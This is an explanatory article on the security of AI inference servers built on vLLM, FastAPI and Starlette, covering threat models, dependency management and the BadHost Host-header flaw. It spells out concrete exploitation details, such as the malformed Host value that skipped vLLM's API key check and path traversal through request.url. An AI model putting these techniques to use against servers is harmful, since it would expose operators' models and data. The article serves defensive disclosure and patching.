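# Security of AI inference servers built on FastAPI, Starlette and vLLM

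## What an inference server is and what can go wrong with it

An inference server is a program that keeps a trained model loaded and answers requests to run it. When someone types a question into a chat application, the application sends the text over a network to an inference server, which runs the model and returns the reply. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly use in-house server software. Those who host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to use open-source servers. Most of these are Python programs with an engine that schedules requests and runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs). The engine is built on general-purpose libraries for web traffic, images and machine learning. A flaw in the engine or any of these libraries can become a flaw in the server.

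### vLLM and its neighbours

The best-known of these programs is vLLM. According to its README, it began in the Sky Computing Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and was released in June 2023. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper behind vLLM, describes how it manages memory. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, uses a lot of GPU memory. vLLM divides it into small fixed-size blocks, much as an operating system pages ordinary memory, and can therefore fit more requests on the same hardware. At the time of the paper, the engine had 8,500 lines of Python, 2,000 lines of C++ and GPU code, and a web front end.

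vLLM has grown a great deal since. The PyTorch Foundation, which looks after the machine-learning library PyTorch, took it on as a hosted project in 2025. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that by July 2026 people were installing vLLM more than 5.6 million times a month and it supported over 1,000 model architectures. Developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, so there is a lot of new code to review.

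Several other programs do similar or adjacent work:

- SGLang is another open-source engine and server, and the closest to vLLM in purpose.
- LMDeploy, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, compresses language models and serves them.
- TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's library for running language models fast on its own GPUs.
- Triton is NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server, which handles models of many kinds and can use vLLM or TensorRT-LLM as its engine (it has nothing to do with the GPU programming language of the same name).
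- Ollama runs models on a person's own computer, behind a small local server.
- LiteLLM is a gateway: it passes requests on to many model providers and holds the keys to all of them.

### What a request contains

A chat request to a vLLM server begins with a few lines of text:

```
POST /v1/chat/completions HTTP/1.1
Host: llm.example.com
Authorization: Bearer my-secret-key
Content-Type: application/json
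```

The top line is the request line, which contains a method (POST, for sending data), a path and a protocol version. The path determines which function the server runs, and a path that triggers a function is called an endpoint. The remaining lines are headers. The Host header identifies the site being requested, because one machine may serve several, and the Authorization header contains the API key. The body follows a blank line. Here it is structured text in JSON format, containing the model's name, the messages so far, and settings such as the maximum length of the reply.

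The client writes every character of an HTTP request, so an attacker can send things that no browser would. The HTTP standard anticipates this in places. For example, a Host header may contain only a host name and an optional port number. If it is missing, duplicated or invalid, the server must refuse the request with error code 400. *Host Header*, a page from a suite of HTTP compliance tests, notes that this is the only header for which the standard explicitly requires that refusal.

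### The path of a request

The bytes arrive at an ASGI server, usually uvicorn. ASGI is the standard interface between Python web servers and the applications they host. Under ASGI (2019), the server handles the network connection and calls the application once for each request. uvicorn parses the bytes and passes on a dictionary, called the scope, with separate entries for the method, path and headers. The body follows in chunks. The HTTP part of the standard, ASGI (2024), requires the server to decode the path but to pass on header values byte for byte as the client sent them. ASGI does not guarantee that the server has rejected malformed headers, but a programmer working one layer up may well assume it has, since the HTTP standard says it should. uvicorn let bad Host values through, which led to a flaw in vLLM's key check that Miggo's *CVE-2026-48746* entry describes.

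Starlette, a Python framework for routing requests, runs on top of uvicorn, and FastAPI is a larger framework that extends Starlette. According to Starlette's documentation, a request passes through middleware, then routing, then the endpoint, which is the function that answers it. Middleware is code that receives every request before the endpoint does. vLLM's key check is a piece of middleware that runs only if the operator has set a key. In vLLM's source code, the check hashes the key from the Authorization header and compares the result with the hashes of the valid keys. The comparison takes the same time whether or not they match, so response times don't help an attacker guess a key. The check skips requests with the method OPTIONS, which browsers use to find out what a server permits, and requests whose path does not begin with one of a few guarded prefixes, such as /v1. Because the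 check runs before routing, it can rely only on the path to identify which function a request will reach, so it is sound only if the router later interprets that path the same way.

Many operators also put a reverse proxy, a web server such as nginx that filters and forwards requests, in front of the inference server. The proxy can report the client's original address and host in extra headers, which FastAPI will trust if the operator configures it to, as FastAPI's *behind a proxy* page explains. Trusting these headers is safe as long as the proxy overwrites any copies the client sent and nobody can reach the server without going through the proxy.

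Starlette now matches the path to a function, and FastAPI checks the body against a declared structure. For example, the messages must be a list and the maximum length must be an integer. This check catches malformed input, but well-formed input can still be unsafe. A valid image address can point into the company's internal network. The setting `n` controls how many independent replies the server generates for one prompt, and a huge value that the declaration allows can exhaust the machine's memory, so vLLM's developers had to add a separate limit. vLLM's *Security* page gives the default limit as 16,384 and suggests something like 64 or 128 for public servers.

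A language model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so vLLM first combines the list of messages using a chat template, a short program that joins them into one text and inserts markers to show who is speaking. The template normally comes with the model, so the server runs logic that the model's publisher wrote. A tokenizer then converts the text into numbers. If a message includes the address of an image, the server also downloads and decodes the image at this stage.

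The steps described so far all happen in one process, the API server. The engine runs in another, EngineCore, and each GPU has its own worker process. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a server with four GPUs therefore runs six processes. *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025) explains that the API server and engine are separate because a Python process normally executes Python code in only one thread at a time, so tokenizing text in the engine's process would hold up the GPU. The API server sends the tokens to EngineCore through a messaging library, ZeroMQ. In the August 2025 code described in Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a thread in EngineCore decodes each message and puts it in a queue. The API server does not pass on the API key, and EngineCore treats anything that arrives on the internal socket as a legitimate request, which is reasonable only if outsiders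 cannot reach that socket.

EngineCore then decides what to run in each step. Yucesoy and Li give an example with three prompts, of 3, 5 and 12 tokens, and a budget of 10 tokens per step. In the first step, the engine can process both shorter prompts in full and 2 tokens of the longest. In the second, the two shorter requests have started to produce output and take one token each, which leaves 8 for the long prompt. Its last 2 tokens wait for a later step. Requests from different people therefore pass through the GPU together. Gordic describes how vLLM joins them into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks so that each request attends only to its own tokens. Two prompts that begin with the same text can also share blocks of the KV cache, even if they come from different users. Inside the engine, only correct bookkeeping by vLLM keeps one user's data separate from another's.

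The new tokens go back to the API server, which turns them into text and usually streams it to the client in pieces. The server sends status code 200, for success, before the first piece, so it has to report any later error within the stream. vLLM's code distinguishes between an error in a single request, which the server can recover from, and the death of the engine, which it can't. If the engine dies, the whole server shuts down and all unfinished requests fail.

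### What an attacker can do, and what for

The most serious outcome is remote code execution, in which the attacker runs their own code on the server with the server's permissions. They can then usually use the GPUs, read prompts as they arrive, copy the model and read the environment variables, where operators often keep credentials. vLLM's documentation mentions cloud storage keys and tokens for Hugging Face, the site where most open models are published. Anyone who can write to vLLM's cache directories may also be able to take over the process without sending a malicious request, because vLLM loads files from those directories without verifying them and some of the formats can run code.

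Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making the server fetch an address the attacker chooses. The attacker may be unable to reach a company's internal network, but the inference server can, and it fetches images on request. A common target is 169.254.169.254, the address where a cloud machine can look up its own configuration, which often includes temporary credentials. An attacker who obtains these credentials may be able to use them to break into other systems.

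Denial of service means making the server crash or stop answering. It gives the attacker no data, but idle GPUs are expensive, and because users share an engine, one bad request can stop the service for all of them. Leaks between users are harder to notice. Prompts contain material such as contracts, medical questions and source code, and a fault in the shared cache, or even a measurable difference in response time, can reveal something about them. Attackers can also use the model without permission, leaving the operator to pay for the GPU time.

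A thief gains little by stealing the weights of the standard Llama model, because anyone can download them. A version that a company has trained further on its own records is worth more to a thief, since the company may have spent heavily on it and the weights may retain traces of the data.

### Four attackers

A stranger on the network has no key or account but can connect to one of the server's ports. What this attacker can do depends mostly on how the operator configured the server: which ports are open, whether a key is set, and which endpoints the key covers. A firewall can block the attacker completely.

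Requiring an API key does not stop an attack by a paying user, who has a valid key, and on a service with open sign-up anyone who pays can get one. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes this kind of attacker, an ordinary client who uses only documented endpoints and sends no malformed traffic. Tests on vLLM and SGLang still found ways for such a client to corrupt other users' answers, slow them almost to a standstill or crash the server.

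An attacker can publish a malicious model and wait for an operator to download it, without ever connecting to the server. Along with its weights, a published model includes configuration files, a tokenizer, a chat template and sometimes Python code. Some older weight files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code when a program loads it. The firewall and the key check don't stop this attack because the operator brings the model onto the server.

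Someone who controls a library that the server installs is in the strongest position, because their code runs inside the server by design and doesn't need a flaw to exploit. In one accidental case, Luu writes, vLLM's automated tests would pass on a Monday and crash on the Wednesday, with nothing in vLLM's own changes to explain it. The cause was a new release of FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, which the build had picked up automatically. A malicious release would have got in the same way. The project has since pinned every package in those tests to an exact version.

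### CVEs, advisories and scores

A flaw found in published software normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The fault in vLLM's key check, for example, is CVE-2026-48746. The explanation is in an advisory, a notice listing which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and which version fixes it. Several bodies may publish advisories on the same flaw, each with its own numbering, and readers can use the CVE number to match them. GitLab's entry for CVE-2026-48746 links to a GitHub advisory (GHSA-94f4-hr76-p5j6), one from the Python community (PYSEC-2026-226), notices from Red Hat, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

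Most advisories also give a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score comes from a short string of ratings, each written as an abbreviation and a letter. Mondoo's *CVE-2023-29406* entry, on an HTTP client that failed to validate Host headers properly, gives a score of 6.5. In that case the attack vector (AV) is the network, the attack complexity (AC) is low, the attacker needs no privileges (PR), the attack requires some user interaction (UI), and the scope is unchanged, which means that the damage stays within the flawed component. The last three ratings cover the damage itself: none to confidentiality (C), high to integrity (I), none to availability (A). Version 3.1 of CVSS assigns a number to each rating and, where the scope is unchanged, combines them like this:

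```
impact         = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
score          = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal
```

A damage rating of "high" counts as 0.56 and "none" as 0, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 2.84. They add up to 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5. If the attack needed no user interaction, the 0.62 would become 0.85 and the score 7.5. A flaw that only lets a stranger crash a server also scores 7.5, because availability has the same weight as integrity. If all three kinds of damage are high, the score is 9.8, which is usual for remote code execution by a stranger. By convention, scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical.

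This base score describes the flaw but does not account for where the software runs. A flaw scored 9.8 on a port that only two machines on a private network can reach may be less urgent than one scored 6.5 on a public endpoint. Some flaws also have no CVE. Developers had confirmed ten of the flaws that Zhao and colleagues reported in vLLM and SGLang, but only two of those ten had CVEs when the paper came out, with requests for more pending. A scan for known CVEs at that point would have missed the other eight.

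## What vLLM depends on and how a library's flaw reaches it

vLLM's developers wrote the scheduler, the memory manager and the endpoints, and they rely on other projects for most of the rest. The package data that vLLM (2026) published with version 0.21.0, in May 2026, lists 69 packages that the server needs. vLLM has since reached version 0.33.0, so some entries will have changed. The table sorts the main ones by job and shows what kind of outside data each group handles. (Structured output means forcing the model's reply into a set format, such as JSON with particular fields.)

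| Job | Main packages | Data from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Web layer | fastapi, pydantic, aiohttp, requests | Requests, and files that a request links to |
| Media decoding | pillow, opencv-python-headless, torchvision, torchaudio | Images, video and audio in requests |
| Templates and structured output | xgrammar, llguidance, outlines_core, lm-format-enforcer, lark | Grammars and format descriptions in requests |
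| Model loading | transformers, tokenizers, sentencepiece, gguf, fastsafetensors | Files from a model's publisher |
| Distributed computing | pyzmq, msgspec, cloudpickle, parts of torch | Messages between the server's own processes |
| GPU libraries | torch, flashinfer-python, tilelang, nvidia-cutlass-dsl | Mostly numbers that other code has prepared |

Most of the remaining packages do smaller jobs, such as drawing progress bars and reporting metrics. Anyone who can send a request can get data into the libraries in the first three rows. The GPU libraries are harder to attack from outside because several layers of other code process the input first.

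Every request passes through Starlette, but it is not among the 69 because it is a transitive dependency: vLLM requires FastAPI, which requires Starlette. vLLM's entry for FastAPI is `fastapi[standard]`, where the brackets specify an optional group of extra packages. *fastapi 0.136.1* (Ramírez, 2026) includes in that group uvicorn, the form parser python-multipart, the template library Jinja2, which also runs chat templates, and a tool for deploying applications to FastAPI Cloud, a hosting service. An inference server has no use for the deployment tool, and FastAPI offers a version of the group without it, but vLLM requires the full group.

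Transitive packages make the total larger than 69, and the exact number depends on the operating system, the kind of GPU and what each library required on the day of installation. Operators can also install optional groups of packages with vLLM. IBM's *ppc64le/linux-v2026.06.0/*, a package page for its build of vLLM 0.21.0, lists groups for audio, video and the network protocol gRPC, among others.

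### How an installer picks versions

Each entry in a requirements list can restrict which versions of a package are allowed. Of vLLM's 69 entries, 22 allow any version, 26 set a minimum but no maximum, 5 set an upper limit and 16 require one exact version. An installer such as pip starts from this list, picks the newest release of each package that fits, reads that release's own requirements and adds them to the list. If two requirements conflict, it tries an older release of one of the packages. It finishes when it finds a combination of versions, one for each package, that satisfies all the requirements, or it reports that no such combination exists.

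This procedure doesn't check whether a version has a known flaw. A package's developers can require a fixed version of a dependency by raising the minimum version or excluding particular releases. vLLM's entry for protobuf, a library for compact structured messages, accepts version 5.29.6 and later in the 5 series but excludes everything in the 6 series before 6.33.5. We would expect these limits if protobuf's developers had fixed the same flaw in both series.

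An upper limit on a library's version can keep a fix out, and requiring an exact version is the strictest form of this. vLLM 0.21.0 requires exactly PyTorch 2.11.0, so if PyTorch's developers released a fix in version 2.11.1, operators would have to override the requirement or wait for a new vLLM release. The wait might be short, since vLLM's developers published four releases between 27 April and 15 May 2026.

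FastAPI limits which Starlette versions it accepts, and this can delay a security fix. In July 2025, it accepted only versions below 0.48.0, according to NewReleases' *pypi fastapi 0.116.1*. The September release raised the limit to 0.49.0, according to NewReleases. On 28 October, Starlette's developers released 0.49.1, which fixed a denial-of-service flaw. Servers running September's FastAPI needed a newer FastAPI to install the fix. A FastAPI release that accepted Starlette 0.49.1 had come out the day before, so operators who were free to upgrade both were barely delayed. Operators whose other software required an older FastAPI had to wait for that software to be updated too. FastAPI's *Release Notes* show that the limit rose again in November, to 0.51.0.

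FastAPI's developers set the limit because Starlette was still below version 1.0, and 1.0 was going to remove some old features. NewReleases' *pypi fastapi 0.128.3*, from February 2026, records that they reimplemented one feature to prepare for the next Starlette and raised the limit to just below 1.0.0. Three weeks later, the notes in NewReleases' *pypi fastapi 0.134.0* mention only a minimum version. Starlette 1.0.0 came out on 22 March, according to NewReleases' *pypi starlette 1.0.0* (2026), and FastAPI 0.136.1, from 23 April, definitely has no upper limit.

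FastAPI had therefore dropped the limit before Starlette 1.0.1 fixed CVE-2026-48710, the Host header flaw that exposed vLLM's key check. Servers could still miss the fix, though. These are the requirements that matter:

```
vLLM 0.21.0                         fastapi >=0.115.0
model-hosting-container-standards   starlette >=0.49.1
FastAPI 0.128.3                     starlette >=0.40.0, <1.0.0
FastAPI 0.136.1                     starlette >=0.46.0
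```

The second line comes from another package on vLLM's dependency list, which adapts the server to Amazon's model hosting. If an operator pins FastAPI to 0.128.3, which vLLM accepts, Starlette must be at least 0.49.1 and below 1.0.0. The newest version in that range is 0.52.1. If the operator requests Starlette 1.0.1 with that FastAPI version, the installer reports a conflict and stops.

A fresh installation with FastAPI 0.136.1 gets the newest Starlette, which includes the fix. On a server that already has Starlette 0.52.1, upgrading vLLM may not upgrade Starlette, because pip normally keeps an installed package if its version satisfies every requirement, and 0.52.1 does. The operator has to request the new Starlette explicitly or install from a lock file that specifies it.

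Linux distributions can change both these limits and the code. In January, Fedora (2026) edited its FastAPI 0.127.1 package to accept Starlette 0.52. Debian's *CVE-2026-48710* page shows that Debian added the Host header fix to its Starlette 0.26.1 and 0.46.1 packages without moving to 1.0.1. A scanner that compares only the main version number would wrongly flag both fixed packages as vulnerable.

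### Copies that a package list does not show

*BADHOST* (2026), a notice from OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security audits of open-source software, warns that checking the Starlette version on the host with Python's `pip list` command is not enough. Many AI tools come with their own copy of Starlette, and operators have to rebuild and redeploy each of those tools separately.

Container images are the most common case. An image is a packaged file system that contains a program and everything it needs, at the versions installed when the image was built. Updating the host does not update the software inside the image. Luu reports more than 2.5 million downloads of vLLM images a month, so many servers probably run from images.

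NVIDIA's *Package Index* lists the contents of one of NVIDIA's images. The image contains Starlette 0.40.0, which is older than the fixes for two Starlette flaws of 2025. NVIDIA may have added the fixes separately, as Debian does, which the version number would not show. The image also has two versions each of typing-extensions and zipp, two small Python libraries, probably because another package includes its own copies. Developers sometimes copy another project's code into their own package, a practice called vendoring, to control exactly which version it uses. When the original project fixes a flaw, the copy still has the flaw until those developers update it.

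Compiled libraries are even harder to see. Python packages usually arrive as wheels, which are archives of ready-to-use files, and a Linux wheel often includes C libraries so that it will run on machines without them. The wheel for OpenCV, one of vLLM's media libraries, contains its own copies of the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. If an operator updates the system's OpenSSL, OpenCV still loads its bundled copy. `pip list` shows only OpenCV's version, so the operator would have to look inside the wheel to find the FFmpeg and OpenSSL versions. A fix to either library reaches the server only when OpenCV's packagers build a new wheel and the operator installs it.

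vLLM's installation instructions now also include a second command, `vllm download-kernels`, which fetches precompiled GPU routines. Files that arrive this way may be missing from a package list as well.

### Installed flaws and reachable ones

Researchers and developers found several flaws in the web layer before 2026, and all five in this table have fixes.

| Library and CVE | Cause | Effect | Fixed in | Reachable in vLLM? |
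|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlette, CVE-2025-62727 | Slow merging of the ranges in a Range header | One request can occupy the processor for a long time | 0.49.1 | Not through the documented endpoints |
| Starlette, CVE-2025-54121 | Writing large uploads to disk in the thread that serves everyone | Other requests wait during the write | 0.47.2 | Yes, through audio uploads |
| python-multipart, CVE-2024-24762 | A search pattern that is extremely slow on some Content-Type headers | The server hangs | 0.0.7 | Yes, through audio uploads |
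| python-multipart, CVE-2024-53981 | A log entry for every stray byte around a form's contents | Logging uses up the processor | 0.0.18 | Yes, through audio uploads |
| h11, CVE-2025-43859 | No check of the line ending after each chunk of a body | Behind some faulty proxies, an attacker can hide one request inside another | 0.16.0 | Only if uvicorn uses h11 |

A Range header lets a client ask for parts of a file, for example to resume a download. A client can request many ranges at once, and Starlette merged any that overlapped. The merging took time roughly proportional to the square of the number of ranges, so a long header could keep the processor busy. According to Starlette's release history (2026), the fault was in FileResponse, the class that sends a file to the client. None of the endpoints listed in vLLM's security documentation serves files, so a server with only those endpoints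 has the faulty code on disk but does not run it. However, vLLM lets operators load plugins that add endpoints, and a plugin that served files through FileResponse would have made the flaw reachable.

The next three flaws all involve multipart forms, the format in which web clients usually upload files. vLLM uses it for two endpoints, `/v1/audio/transcriptions` and `/v1/audio/translations`, which turn speech into text. FastAPI runs the form parser only for endpoints that declare form fields, so a server that offers only a text model is not exposed in this way. On a server with a speech model, an attacker needs a valid API key to use either endpoint if the operator has set one. vLLM's 25 MB limit on audio files probably does not help much, because the server checks it only after Starlette has parsed the upload.

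openSUSE's *python fastapi.changes* records that FastAPI 0.115.7, from January 2025, raised its minimum python-multipart version to 0.0.18, which brought the fix for the logging flaw to new installations. Any vLLM 0.21.0 installation that meets all its requirements also has both Starlette fixes, because the Amazon package needs Starlette 0.49.1. The flaws in the table are therefore mainly a concern for older servers and images.

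The h11 flaw is in how it handles chunked encoding, in which a client sends the body of a request in pieces. Each piece begins with its length and ends with a two-character line break. h11 skipped those two characters without checking them. A proxy with a different parsing flaw could treat data as part of one request's body when h11 read that data as a separate request. The proxy would then never apply its filters to the second request.

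This needs a faulty proxy as well as h11, and vLLM normally doesn't use h11 to read incoming requests. uvicorn can use either h11 or a faster parser called httptools. It uses httptools when that package is installed, and `fastapi[standard]` normally installs it.

A scanner that sorts by CVSS score would put the h11 flaw (9.1) ahead of the Starlette upload flaw (5.3), which is the wrong order for a default vLLM server with a speech model. A client can reach the upload flaw on that server but normally cannot reach the h11 flaw. Upgrading both libraries is still sensible, because a later change of settings can make unused code reachable.

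### One maintainer for three libraries

uvicorn, Starlette and python-multipart handle successive steps of an upload to vLLM, and one developer, Marcelo Trylesinski, maintains all three. In *Open Source*, a blog with yearly reports on this work, Trylesinski gives a total of 136 hours for the three projects in 2024, or about two and a half hours a week. The figure comes from WakaTime, a tool that mainly logs time in a code editor. Trylesinski writes that most of the work is answering questions, reviewing changes and investigating problems, so the true total is probably higher.

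Use of Starlette, the web framework under vLLM, has grown much faster than the time one person has to maintain it. Starlette had 57 million downloads a month at the time of the 2024 report and 325 million when version 1.0 came out. Automated builds download packages repeatedly, so it has far fewer users than that. Very few people maintain Starlette, and they merged 144 changes between the two reports. By comparison, a single vLLM release, 0.22.0, contained 459 commits from 230 contributors, according to NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.22.0*.

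Coding agents have added to the maintenance workload. Trylesinski says many of the issues, proposed changes and security advisories that people now file using these agents are noise. Bad issues are easy to close, but an advisory can look genuine, and checking it usually takes a long time. When OSTIF published its notice about the Host header flaw, Starlette's maintainer was also working through many other security reports.

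Trylesinski has help with Starlette. More than 290 people have contributed to it, Trylesinski's employer, the software company Pydantic, supports the work, and the sponsors include Hugging Face and FastAPI's author. But contributors who each send a patch or two cannot easily take over judging a security report and deciding how to fix the flaw. OSTIF notes that if Starlette's maintainer had declined to fix the Host header flaw, thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves individually.

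### The Rust front end

vLLM's developers are working on a replacement for the Python web layer, written in Rust. It first appeared as an experiment in version 0.22.0, and vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)* page places its source code in the main repository from 0.23.0 onwards. It is optional, and the page's instructions turn it on with an environment variable.

The Rust program takes over the API server's work and communicates with the engine through ZeroMQ, as the Python version does. Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, the documentation of an earlier standalone version, describes a Python process that starts first, passes the open network socket to the Rust program and then supervises it. The engine remains in Python.

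With the Rust front end on, requests should no longer pass through uvicorn, Starlette, FastAPI or python-multipart, so clients should not be able to reach flaws in those libraries through the main API. The packages stay on disk as long as vLLM's requirements include FastAPI, so scanners will keep reporting them. vLLM still uses PyTorch, the GPU libraries and the engine's model-loading code.

Rust prevents many kinds of memory error, but the five flaws in the table came from slow algorithms, blocking writes, excessive logging and lenient parsing, all of which are possible in Rust. The new front end also has its own libraries. The Rust compiler normally builds these into the finished program, so `pip list` does not list them.

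## How one character in a header bypassed authentication

In January 2026, the German security company X41 D-Sec was auditing vLLM's source code when it found that a malformed Host header could get a request past the API key check. The cause was in Starlette, so other programs were vulnerable too. The Starlette flaw is CVE-2026-48710, which its discoverers named BadHost. The resulting vulnerability in vLLM has its own number, CVE-2026-48746, and both have fixes.

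### Two versions of one path

An HTTP request normally gives the path and the host name separately. Application code sometimes needs the whole address, for example to build a link back to the same site, so Starlette provides it as `request.url`. Before the fix, Starlette joined the scheme (`http` or `https`), the `Host` header value and the path into one string, then split that string back into parts with a URL parser.

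This works as long as the Host header contains only a host name and perhaps a port. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) gives an example in which it contains more:

```
GET /foo HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com/abc?bar=
```

The joined string is `http://example.com/abc?bar=/foo`. In a URL, the first slash after the host starts the path, and a question mark ends the path and starts the query, which holds extra parameters. The parser therefore splits the string like this:

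| Part | Ordinary request for /foo | X41's request for /foo |
|---|---|---|
| Host | example.com | example.com |
| Path | /foo | /abc |
| Query | (none) | bar=/foo |

The real path is now the value of a query parameter called `bar`, and `request.url.path` is `/abc`. Starlette's router uses `scope["path"]` instead of the rebuilt URL. The ASGI server took that value from the request line, so the router still runs the function for `/foo`.

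Adding a question mark to the `Host` header bypasses authentication in X41's demonstration program, which has a public front page and a secret page at `/admin`. Its middleware lets a request through if `request.url.path` is empty or a single slash, and refuses everything else. With the header `Host: foo`, a request for `/admin` gets error 403. With `Host: foo?`, the rebuilt URL is `http://foo?/admin`, whose path is empty, so the middleware lets the request through and the router serves the secret page.

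### Checks that read the rebuilt path

X41's middleware uses an allowlist, which refuses any path not on a short list. This is usually safer than a blocklist, which refuses only the listed paths. Trylesinski, Starlette's maintainer, uses a blocklist in *CVE-2026-48710: A Maintainer's Perspective* (2026) that refuses any path starting with `/admin`. An attacker can bypass the allowlist with a Host header that produces a permitted path, and the blocklist with one that produces almost any path that doesn't start with `/admin`.

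Reading `scope["path"]` in the middleware prevents this attack, even though the client also controls that value. The router uses the same value, so an attacker who changes it to get past the check also changes which function runs. If the path in the request line is `/abc`, the middleware checks `/abc` and the router looks for a function at `/abc`.

X41 recommends going further and basing authentication on the endpoint, so that the check applies to a function however the client requests it. Trylesinski cites a similar argument from Giovanni Barillari, who develops the ASGI server Granian, that access decisions shouldn't depend on the path, host or query. Switching to `scope["path"]` stops the Host header from affecting the check, but comparing paths as text can still give the wrong result because of a trailing slash, a capital letter or a percent-encoded character.

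The flaw can do damage even where no authentication is involved. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, nic-lovin describes a function that adds `request.url.path` to the name of a folder and returns the file it finds there. A Host header containing several `../` steps, each meaning "go up one folder", makes the function look for files elsewhere in the file system. nic-lovin recommends serving files with Starlette's own StaticFiles class.

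X41 used automated analysis to look for middleware that relied on `request.url` and found it in several popular open-source projects. The consequences ranged from bypassed authentication to server-side request forgery and, in some cases, remote code execution. Starlette's flaw can lead to code execution indirectly, by giving an attacker access to an endpoint that runs their code, such as one that loads plugins.

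### The key check in vLLM

CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026), a copy of vLLM's advisory, quotes the faulty check from version 0.14.0. These are the two lines that matter:

```
url_path = URL(scope=scope).path.removeprefix(root_path)
...
if url_path.startswith("/v1") and not self.verify_token(headers):
```

The first line rebuilds the URL with Starlette's code and takes the path from it. It also removes any prefix the operator has set for a server that sits under a subfolder of a larger site. The last line refuses a request only if the path starts with `/v1` and the key is invalid. If the Host header makes the path start with anything else, the first condition is false and Python never calls `verify_token`. The request continues to the router, which uses the real path, such as `/v1/chat/completions`, and the model runs.

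Miggo's entry illustrates the attack with a Host value containing `/v1/models`. In the code above, that value would produce a path starting with `/v1` and trigger the key check, so an attacker would need a different value.

The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. It mattered only on servers where the operator had set a key and an attacker could deliver the malformed header. Some of vLLM's endpoints never required a key, so they were open regardless of the flaw. An attacker who bypassed the key check could use the model at the operator's expense and query a private model that the operator had meant to restrict to certain users.

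vLLM's developers fixed the check by reading `scope["path"]` directly. Upgrading Starlette also fixes it, because the old vLLM code used Starlette's `URL` class, the part that Starlette 1.0.1 repaired. vLLM 0.21.0 with Starlette 1.0.1 should therefore be safe from this attack, though a scanner that looks only at vLLM's version will flag it. vLLM 0.22.0 with Starlette 0.52.1 has a sound key check as well, but any middleware the operator has added may still read the wrong path.

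### What Starlette 1.0.1 changed

Trylesinski (2026), in *Ignore malformed `Host` header when constructing `request.url`*, added a pattern that the Host value must match before Starlette will use it in the URL:

```
^([a-z0-9.-]+|\[[a-f0-9]*:[a-f0-9.:]+\])(?::[0-9]+)?$
```

The pattern accepts a name or address made of letters, digits, dots and hyphens, or an IPv6 address in square brackets, optionally followed by a colon and a port number. Letters can be upper or lower case. The pattern rejects slashes, question marks and the other characters that could move the start or end of the path.

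If the Host value doesn't match, Starlette builds the URL from the server address supplied by the ASGI server. If that address is missing, Starlette uses the path alone. The patch includes tests that send requests to `/admin` with six malformed Host values, each containing a different forbidden character, and check that the rebuilt path is still `/admin`.

Patched Starlette still accepts a request with an invalid Host header, although the HTTP standard requires a server to answer it with error 400. The original header also stays in the request data, so code that reads it directly can still receive an attacker's text. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the standard's rule for rebuilding a URL from such a request is to leave the host empty. Starlette fills in a fallback host instead, but the path is correct either way.

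The pattern is also stricter than the general URL standard, which permits underscores in host names. Private networks sometimes use names like `model_server`. A request to such a name still reaches the right function, but `request.url` contains the server's address instead of the name.

The client supplies two strings in the rebuilt URL, the Host value and the path, and this patch checked only the Host value. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54282* (2026) described a related flaw in the path. A path normally starts with a slash, which separates it from the host. If it starts with an `@` instead, the parser treats the real host name as a user name and the text after the `@` as the host. This time `request.url.hostname` was wrong, so code that uses the host name to decide whether to trust a request could get the wrong result.

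### Why a proxy often blocked the attack

X41's demonstration worked on four ASGI servers (uvicorn, Hypercorn, Daphne and Granian), none of which rejected the malformed header. Operators often place another web server in front of these. According to OSTIF, nginx, Apache and the content-delivery service Cloudflare all reject X41's test request by default. They check the Host header when the request arrives, so a rejected request never reaches uvicorn or Starlette. vLLM's advisory says that servers behind a standards-compliant web server such as nginx are not affected.

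OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026), a copy of Starlette's advisory, is more cautious and says a proxy helps only if it rejects or corrects the bad header before forwarding the request and the application doesn't trust other headers that a client can use to set the host, such as X-Forwarded-Host. OSTIF also advises testing any proxy that accepts HTTP/3, a newer version of the protocol, because it may handle the host differently.

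Many AI servers have no such proxy. SecWest's *BadHost* (2026) says that people routinely run them directly on uvicorn in laboratories, on workstations and on internal networks. It gives no figures, but vLLM runs this way when someone follows the simplest instructions. An internal network keeps out strangers on the internet, but not an attacker who has already broken into another machine on it.

### From discovery to disclosure

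The first five dates below come from X41's advisory. SecWest adds the launch of the website.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | X41 finds the flaw |
| 4 February | X41 writes a demonstration and contacts Starlette's developers |
| 5 February | The developers reply |
| 1 March | The developers propose a patch |
| 21 May | The developers release the patch in Starlette 1.0.1 |
| 22 May | X41 publishes its advisory, and badhost.org opens with a free scanner |

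The developers proposed a patch within four weeks of hearing about the flaw but took another 81 days to release it. In that time, they published Starlette 1.0.0 on 22 March without the fix. The patch added or removed 14 lines of code, excluding tests.

In February, at about the same time as X41, nic-lovin independently reported the flaw to Starlette. The flaw had existed since at least version 0.8.3, so two reports in one month may have been a coincidence. Even so, they made it more likely that someone else would find it before the patch came out, which was a reason to hurry.

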